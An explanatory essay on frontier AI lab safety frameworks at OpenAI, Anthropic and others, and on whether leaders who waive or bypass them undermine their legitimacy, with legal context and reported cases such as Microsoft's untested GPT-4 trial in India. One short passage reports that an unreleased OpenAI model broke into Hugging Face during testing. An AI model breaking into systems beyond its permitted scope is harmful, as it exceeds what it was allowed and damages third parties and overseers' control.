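# Whether frontier lab safety commitments stay legitimate when leadership exempts itself

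## Safety commitments, legitimacy and what counts as self-exemption

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the lab tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides. A safety commitment is any specific promise in such a framework, a public pledge or an internal policy. Staff have to work within these commitments, but the senior leaders who wrote or approved them sometimes waive them, rewrite them or go ahead without them. Whether the commitments stay legitimate when that happens is a question about both the rules and how people react to rule-breaking, so a director, auditor, employee, regulator or reporter judging a case needs terms for both.

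### What a safety framework is

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to the updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

In most of the frameworks, the lab names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability, typically before release and often during training. If a model comes close to the threshold, the lab must have particular safeguards ready, such as limits on what users can get out of the model and tighter security around its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model). If the safeguards are not ready, the lab holds back the release or, in some cases, stops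 developing the model. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve also provide for revising the policy, so each lab can change its own rules.

Most of these promises began as voluntary ones. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which calls them "voluntary commitments". The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) later required the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and comply with a framework. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The statute lists ten topics that a framework must cover and mostly lets the lab decide how to address them.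 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies some power to check it. According to the paper, New York and Illinois have since adopted similar schemes.

At the federal level the promises remain voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed a Joint Commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) places the agreement within a self-regulatory approach. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the latest step, a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors. So a leader who departs from a commitment may be breaking a state law or only the company's word, and any assessment of the case should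 begin by establishing which.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025) separates the question of why people accept the power others have over them from the question of whether they should. The first concerns perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a rule or authority deserves obedience apart from any reward or punishment. The second concerns normative legitimacy, whether the rule or authority does deserve obedience, regardless of what anyone believes.

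The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises the sociologist Max Weber's classic account of why people believe an order is legitimate. The three main reasons are that it has existed for a long time, that they have faith in its rulers, or that they trust its legality. Weber thought that belief in legitimacy holds an order together more firmly than self-interest or habit does. An AI lab has little tradition to draw on, but it has rules and may well have a founder whom the staff admire. When the founder breaks the rules, these two sources of legitimacy conflict, and some employees will side with the founder and see no problem.

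The psychologist Tom Tyler applied the idea to the workplace. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005), he defines legitimacy as employees' view that the organisation is entitled to have its rules obeyed and that they are responsible for obeying them. He links this view to rule-following and traces it largely to the fairness of the company's procedures. But he assumes that leaders want their staff to follow the rules, and expressly sets aside leaders who create an unethical climate so that they can break rules for personal profit. The article therefore doesn't directly show what effect self-exemption has.

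The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a useful test of normative legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that an authority is justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. For example, an engineer already has reason not to let a dangerous model leak, so on this view a security rule has authority over her if obeying it makes her better at preventing leaks.

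A lab might require a second engineer to approve any copying of model weights. If the rule stops thefts but staff resent it and think it is just for show, it has normative legitimacy but lacks perceived legitimacy. If a software fault then made the system approve every request automatically, while staff went on trusting it and waiting for their approvals, the rule would have perceived legitimacy but no longer normative legitimacy, because it would not block any copying.

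Raz's and Philip Pettit's accounts differ on whether a leader's exception damages a rule's normative legitimacy or only the perception of it. On Raz's test, the approval rule may keep its claim on the engineer even if the chief executive ignores it, because it still helps her act well. The exception matters when the rule's value depends on everyone following it. For example, restricting access to model weights does little to protect them if the chief executive takes a copy home. Pettit, as the same encyclopedia describes his view, makes a state's legitimacy depend on whether it imposes its order in an appropriate way, however just that order may be. Applied to a company, this would mean that a rule could lose its legitimacy because of how leaders apply it, even while it still prevents harm. Pettit's account does not automatically apply to companies, though, since an engineer can leave a lab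 more easily than a citizen can leave a state.

David Beetham takes a position in between. He objected to Weber that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. Secrecy can protect the perception of legitimacy for a while. But on Beetham's view, if a lab's staff think that safety rules should bind everyone, a hidden exception for the chief executive lacks legitimacy because it fails by their standards, even if they never hear of it and remain content.

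### Five kinds of departure

Self-exemption here means that senior leaders break a rule that binds others, either because they excuse themselves from it or because nobody enforces it against them. People apply the label to five different things. The invented examples below involve a lab whose framework requires an outside group to test every new model before release.

| What happened | Invented example | Self-exemption? |
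|---|---|---|
| A decision the rules assign to leaders | The framework lets the chief executive rule on unclear test results after hearing the safety team, and she approves a release against the team's advice. | No |
| A disclosed waiver | At the chief executive's request the board lets one model launch untested, and it publishes the decision with its reasons. | Borderline: it depends on who really granted it |
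| An amendment | The leadership deletes the testing requirement for all future models and publishes the new text. | Usually no; borderline if the leaders timed it to fit a case of their own |
| An undisclosed exception | The chief executive privately tells a product team to launch without the test. | Yes |
| A breach that nobody enforces | A vice-president launches a model without the test, the compliance officer finds out, and nobody acts. | Yes |

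Much of this vocabulary already exists in American securities law. In a January 2003 rule, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required companies to disclose any amendment to, or waiver from, the ethics code that covers their chief executive and senior financial officers. The SEC defined a waiver as the company's approval of a material departure from the code, and an "implicit waiver" as the company's failure to act within a reasonable time on a material departure that an executive officer knows about. The second definition fits the unenforced breach almost exactly. Under it, a vice-president who skips a test unnoticed has broken a safety rule, but the company has not excused the breach unless someone senior learns of it and the company still fails to act within a reasonable time. The SEC's rule covers ethics codes, so its definitions apply to safety frameworks only by analogy.

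Companies have the most leeway in deciding what counts as an assigned decision and what counts as a waiver. *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* criticises some companies for reading "waiver" in a "hypertechnical" way, and so approving a senior officer's conflict of interest without reporting it. Such a company might reason that if its code forbids conflicts unless the board approves them, an approved conflict does not depart from the code. A safety framework could allow the same evasion. If it lets the chief executive release a model whenever she judges the risk acceptable, she can hardly break it, so it commits her to very little. For an assigned decision to be clearly distinct from self-exemption, the rule must set conditions that the leader could fail to meet.

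Whether a waiver is a self-exemption depends on who granted it. A board that can refuse the chief executive, and sometimes does, is a check on her. If she controls the board or signs the waiver herself, it is a self-exemption even when it is published. The SEC required companies to report the date of the waiver and the name of the officer who benefits, which is about the minimum an outsider needs to tell these cases apart.

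Amendments are harder to judge, because a real amendment binds everyone from then on and labs have good reasons to revise new rules, which they do often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from February 2026 or later. Some revisions may be trivial, so the count alone is weak evidence (the SEC exempts technical and administrative changes from disclosure for the same reason). In the largest change, version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This counts as an amendment under the definition above, not a self-exemption, because Anthropic made the change openly, applied it to the whole company, and gave its reasons, chiefly that if it paused alone, less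 careful rivals would take the lead.

Williams and Freund also point out that an escape clause in a footnote to the older text would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Using the clause would have been allowed under the rules, even though many outsiders would have seen a broken promise. Anthropic could also still pause after dropping the commitment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

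Timing can turn an amendment into a self-exemption. If leaders delete a requirement the week before their own model would have failed it, and restore it a month later, they have given themselves a waiver written as a general rule. California's law only partly addresses this. A large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, but it has thirty days to do so and can release a model before then.

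A lab may have sound security reasons for not announcing that it has departed from a rule. If an independent board approved and recorded the departure, the leaders did not grant it to themselves, even if they kept it secret. California's statute similarly lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. In the table's example of an undisclosed exception, nobody other than the leaders approved it, and there is no record for a later investigator to read.

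### Personal exemption and company-wide departure

The examples in the table all concern releases by the lab as a whole, but a leader can also exempt only herself. If staff may not keep model weights on their own laptops but the chief executive keeps them on hers, the rule still binds everyone else, and she is treating them unfairly. When she orders the launch of an untested model, the whole company breaks its promise, mainly to people outside it such as users, regulators and the public. Employees are not left following a rule that she ignores. Some may be pleased to skip the testing, while others find that she has made them take part in the breach.

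The company-wide case can still be self-exemption, because the chief executive exempts her own use of power. An engineer who launched an untested model on his own initiative would presumably lose his job, but the chief executive does the same thing by giving an order.

The SEC's disclosure rule and SB 53 deal with different kinds of exemption. The SEC rule requires a company to disclose which individual officer received a waiver. It covers the chief executive because the SEC thought it reasonable to expect a company to hold its head to at least the standards it sets for its finance officers. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, but does not address which executive gave the order. It also does not require a separate public notice when a lab waives its framework for a single model. Evidence about one kind of exemption therefore needs checking before it is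 applied to the other, since resenting a boss who ignores a laptop rule is different from feeling uneasy about working for a company that has broken its word.

### Compliance, whistleblowing and outside trust

Self-exemption could affect three things, one of which is staff compliance. Tyler distinguishes between employees' general conformity to policy and their voluntary deference to it, which means following the rules even when they could get away with ignoring them. Safety work probably depends heavily on voluntary deference, since a researcher who runs a dangerous-capability test half-heartedly may leave no trace of it.

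Another is whistleblowing, the reporting of suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. SB 53 specifically protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they may report, among other things, a lab's breach of its own framework. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

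The last is outside trust, meaning whether regulators, customers and the public still believe that the lab will keep its promises. Even an open amendment can reduce this trust. Williams and Freund found that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments after version 3.0 because Anthropic had let the pause commitment look more binding than it was.

These outcomes can change independently. An employee who loses faith in the leadership might cut corners, or she might follow the safety rules more stubbornly and take her evidence to the attorney general. In the second case, outsiders would trust the lab less because an employee still took the commitment seriously enough to come forward.

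## Who is allowed to make exceptions under the labs' own rules

Whether a departure counts as self-exemption depends on which decisions the lab's rules had already given to its leaders. Labs usually set this out in a governance section, sometimes in an appendix, where a reader can look for who recommends, who decides, who can reverse the decision, who must be told, and what permits a departure from the usual safeguards. The exact wording matters because a committee that "reviews" or "oversees" a release may have no power to stop it. It also matters who appoints the advisers and who can change the document, because a leader who controls both rarely needs a waiver.

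### OpenAI

The older of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains the company's own decision rules. It distinguishes "High" capabilities, which make existing routes to severe harm easier, from "Critical" ones, which open new routes. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too.

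OpenAI staff test each model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

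The advisory group has little independence. The chief executive or the designate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". As written, that clause lets the chief executive release a model before the group has reported, though it was probably meant to stop a slow committee from holding up a decision. OpenAI's own rules assign these decisions to the chief executive, so overriding or bypassing the group does not count as self-exemption under them.

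The group also recommends amendments to the framework, and the chief executive decides on them. The framework does not require the board to consent first, although the board's power to reverse decisions presumably covers amendments.

Some of OpenAI's rules are specific enough that a leader could break them. OpenAI must run automated tests on every covered model before release, and for major releases it must publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for going ahead. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and its chief executive has the final say on it, which weakens the rule.

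That rule became relevant in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework after finding that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and still cited the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. It appears not to have published the replacement by early December, so the 2025 text is still the standard for judging its leaders.

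The rules also depend on staff to carry them out. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The framework gives that team no vote, but the advisory group can judge a model only if someone has tested it and written the report.

The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and was written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the older framework, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The older framework covers only disasters that cause at least thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

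OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The section on responsibility does not name the person who approves a release, and refers readers to the older framework for that detail.

The section on change management lists who may propose an update, including the advisory group, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. Although the heading is "Update and approval process", nothing under it identifies who approves a change, so a director or auditor would have to ask.

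### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and why it thinks going ahead is justified. Internal experts draft the report and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, then approve it and make the "ultimate determination" on release and development plans.

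Anthropic therefore requires two people to agree where OpenAI requires one. The value of the second person's agreement depends on the officer's independence, but the policy does not state who appoints or dismisses the officer or what happens if the two disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches, though at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's conduct.

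After Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they must promptly share it and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors and keep it to its public-benefit mission. In most cases the board and the Trust learn of a decision only after it is made. The board has more power over the policy's wording, because it must approve, in consultation with the Trust, any changes the two officials propose. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a change to the Preparedness Framework without anyone else's agreement.

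The Trust gained some powers of its own in version 3.2, in April 2026. In version 3.0, two months earlier, Anthropic had promised only to consult the Trust and the board when choosing outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval for its choice. The Trust can also request a review of all or part of a report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

Otherwise, an outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report meets the second condition. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The chief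 executive and the officer will normally have decided by the time the comments arrive.

Whether a model is "highly capable" depends on whether Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

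Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model. But the duty to commission a review applies to reports on models that cross the threshold, so Anthropic could say it had reached the threshold while holding that no model had yet triggered the duty. The Trust's power to request a review is valuable here because it does not depend on how Anthropic classifies its models.

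The policy also includes a general permission to depart from safeguards. Anthropic promises to either keep the safeguards described in a Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Outsiders could therefore wait months to learn that a safeguard had lapsed. The policy does not specify who may authorise a deviation, so an investigator would need internal records to tell whether it was a waiver or a breach that nobody acted on.

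Anthropic has disclosed some small lapses. In October 2024, for example, it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months in its new policy. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were good.

For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would prevent anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the limits on internal use. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other companies do not.

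Some of Anthropic's promises are outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), its chief executive described voluntary steps the company had taken towards the legislation he wants, and said he hoped to "formalize" them over time. Until the company does so, the policy's amendment rules do not cover them, and a later chief executive might be able to drop them without asking the board.

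| | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with comments from other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | No express power, beyond the board's ordinary authority over management |
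| Who must be told | The board committee has access to the process, staff can request a summary, and the public gets the main results of major releases | The board and the Trust get the report, at least 200 employees see it in full, and the public sees a redacted version |
| What permits a departure | A rival's release of a dangerous model, on conditions | Reporting the deviation afterwards |
| Who changes the rules | Chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

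### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Both labs' rules allow an exception in response to competition. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area, such as biological weapons, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

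The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one lab prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable if the rival's model is an equal substitute, but much weaker if OpenAI's is easier to use or reaches far more people. The framework doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to check. Under the ordinary procedure, the chief executive would decide after the advisory group makes a recommendation. The framework sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement.

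Exceptions may also happen less visibly. The advisory group already considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could lead it to accept weaker protection for a particular model without anyone formally using the clause, and so without the announcement.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, whatever its rivals have done. If OpenAI's leaders lowered a safeguard in response to a rival, this newer framework would still require them to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, although OpenAI would make that judgment too.

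Anthropic requires more people to agree. If a rival releases a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would add little to the danger. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to release, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is the strongest check on the chief executive in either lab's framework, but nobody is assigned to decide what counts as a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the two people whose power the check limits may also decide when it applies.

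Some of Anthropic's promises also become stricter depending on what rivals do. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them or delay. Both promises depend on Anthropic's assessment of other companies' progress, and outsiders would find that assessment hard to dispute.

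### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers also kept these decisions inside the company in the frameworks they published in 2025. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision based on a written recommendation. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. xAI assigned particular risks to "risk owners" among its staff.

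A council is harder for one executive to push aside than an advisory group the executive appoints, but only if the council's members can refuse without risking their jobs. Anyone judging a case at one of these companies should consult the version of the rules in force on the day of the decision.

### What the law adds

Besides California's SB 53, New York and the European Union have rules of their own.

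| Law | Dates | Maximum penalty | A gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The developer writes its own framework and can amend it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force in December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signing the Code is optional |

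Because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own internal governance, a chief executive who makes the final decision under the framework can override the safety advisers without breaking the law. The state's attorney general would have grounds to sue if leaders skipped a step the framework requires. Even then the penalty is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for the smallest company that must follow its framework.

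The state may also not be able to enforce the document that contains the decision rules. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The older *Preparedness Framework* contains the advisory group's duties, the board's power to reverse decisions and the rival-release clause. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the older document's appendix for "additional detail", and a court might treat that appendix as part of the legal commitment or merely as background. Anthropic similarly calls its policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

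An employee or reporter who finds a broken promise should therefore check which document contains it. A promise made only in a voluntary policy may still matter legally, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lab that meant its promise and later changed its mind probably would not have violated this provision.

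New York's law will also create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, implement it and assign internal responsibility for risk. The fines are for breaching the Act, so a company's failure to follow its framework matters mainly as evidence of a breach. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to show compliance another way.

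OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code, so outsiders may not see all the rules its leaders are supposed to follow. If OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the Code, it commits to drafting and carrying out a plan to correct the failure. The board of an Irish subsidiary oversees this, and its directors would need to be willing to oppose the parent company's chief executive.

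### Should the chief executive have the final say?

One argument for leaving the decision to the chief executive is speed. A lab that discovers overnight that its model can break into hospital networks shouldn't have to wait for a board meeting before it shuts off access. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for such emergencies, in which the advisory group's chair works directly with leadership. Chief executives can also use their discretion to be more careful than the rules require. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no commitment requires it.

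The chief executive may also know more than anyone else who could decide. Safety staff understand the test results but may not know about a security breach, a government warning or a competitor's plans. And if one person makes the decision, the board and the public know whom to hold responsible, whereas committee members can blame each other.

The need for speed is a much better reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person release it. A lab that delays a launch loses money and perhaps a competitive lead, but few emergencies can be solved only by a new release. A lab could let its chief executive halt a release alone but require a second approval to go ahead against safety advice. The chief executive is also responsible for revenue, so the person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable is under the most commercial pressure.

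The chief executive's superior information is a reason to include them in the decision, but it also makes the decision harder for anyone else to check. Directors who receive only management's summary will find it hard to see what management left out. OpenAI's board committee can demand reports, and Anthropic's Trust can request an outside review, but both have to suspect a problem first.

Accountability requires someone who can find out about a bad decision and do something about it. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, but by then users may have had the model for days. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that won't undo a cyberattack someone has already carried out with it.

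## How to tell whether leaders exempted themselves: the AI cases

Published rules show what a lab's leaders were allowed to decide. To tell whether they exceeded that authority in a particular case, an investigator needs the rules in force at the time, the name of whoever approved the departure from them, and some record of the approval. Labs publish the rules but rarely the names or records, so most of what the public knows comes from court testimony, newspaper leaks and watchdog complaints. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy.

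A company's own admission is usually the best evidence, followed by sworn testimony from someone who took part. Anonymous accounts are weaker unless the company confirms the main facts. When a watchdog alleges that a lab broke a published rule, the two sides often agree on what happened but disagree about what the rule means, in which case readers can check the wording themselves.

### The GPT-4 test in India

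OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft never got the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

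In the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw also denied that the India tests had used OpenAI models. He added that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023.

Sworn testimony has since contradicted Microsoft on the main point. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to AIChief, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it. She did not think the model was dangerous, but she worried about the precedent, because labs will need safety processes that people reliably follow once the technology is more powerful.

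There is fairly good evidence that the test came before the review, but much less evidence about who authorised it. Presumably someone at Microsoft did, and nothing public shows that Altman or any other OpenAI leader agreed to it in advance. The complaint against Altman is about what he did afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he didn't tell OpenAI's directors that the test had gone ahead without approval. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire him in November 2023.

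Of the five kinds of departure, this is the one where a rule is broken and nobody enforces it. Microsoft committed the breach, and OpenAI's leaders share the blame only if they knew and let it pass. A director investigating today would want to know when Altman learned of the test. He failed to enforce the rule if he knew while the test was running, but failed only to report the breach if he found out later.

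### What Altman said the safety board had approved

In two other accounts, Altman misdescribed what the same board had approved or needed to approve. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports the earlier case, in which he told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that that board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

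Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the other account under oath, in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, according to a Verge report republished by TechYes (2026). AI Directory adds that Kwon's version did not match Altman's, and that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway.

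According to SarkariForms, Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and about what the legal department had said. She and Murati were probably describing the same episode. If McCauley learned of it from Murati, her testimony doesn't independently confirm Murati's.

A stronger version of the story also came up at the trial, as a hypothetical. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains, Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove. His answer is not evidence that the release skipped review.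 If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, her account contradicts Molo's, because she got the model reviewed.

Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). But Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", though he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Toner described a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight. This testimony is evidence about Altman's general candour. It makes Murati's account more believable, but it doesn't show what he said to her. Murati described her criticism as "completely management related". She wanted him to stop undermining her ability to do her job.

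An advisory jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati.

A legal department can have good reason to decide that a review rule does not cover some model, such as a small update to one that has already passed. That would be a decision the rules assign. A leader who invents the legal advice makes an undisclosed exception look like an assigned decision, and colleagues who trust him will go along with it. If Murati is right, Altman's statement was an attempt at an undisclosed exception, and it failed because she asked the lawyer. Her testimony is first-hand and sworn, and she named a person who could confirm or deny it, so it is the best evidence in any of these cases that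 a leader tried to get around a safety check. It is stronger evidence that the statement was false than that Altman knew it was false. He may have misunderstood Kwon or exaggerated something Kwon had told him.

Anyone told that a release has been cleared can do what Murati did and ask whoever supposedly cleared it. OpenAI's directors could likewise have asked the safety board for its decisions on the three GPT-4 enhancements instead of relying on the chief executive's summary.

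### A week of tests for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it also set up its preparedness programme. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply that programme's framework. At the time, the framework called for human evaluators, including trained biologists, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough.

Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's leaders chose the May launch date and that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet it. The testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, the company invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, says the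 testing took nine days.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the main fact in these anonymous complaints, which would otherwise be hard to weigh. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had resolved not to work that way again. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work.

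The team member also described a precaution that makes the party look less damning. In April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed what the company released, but only if the testers had time to find the problem and the Safety Advisory Group had time to study their findings. The team had warned the group that its time would be short.

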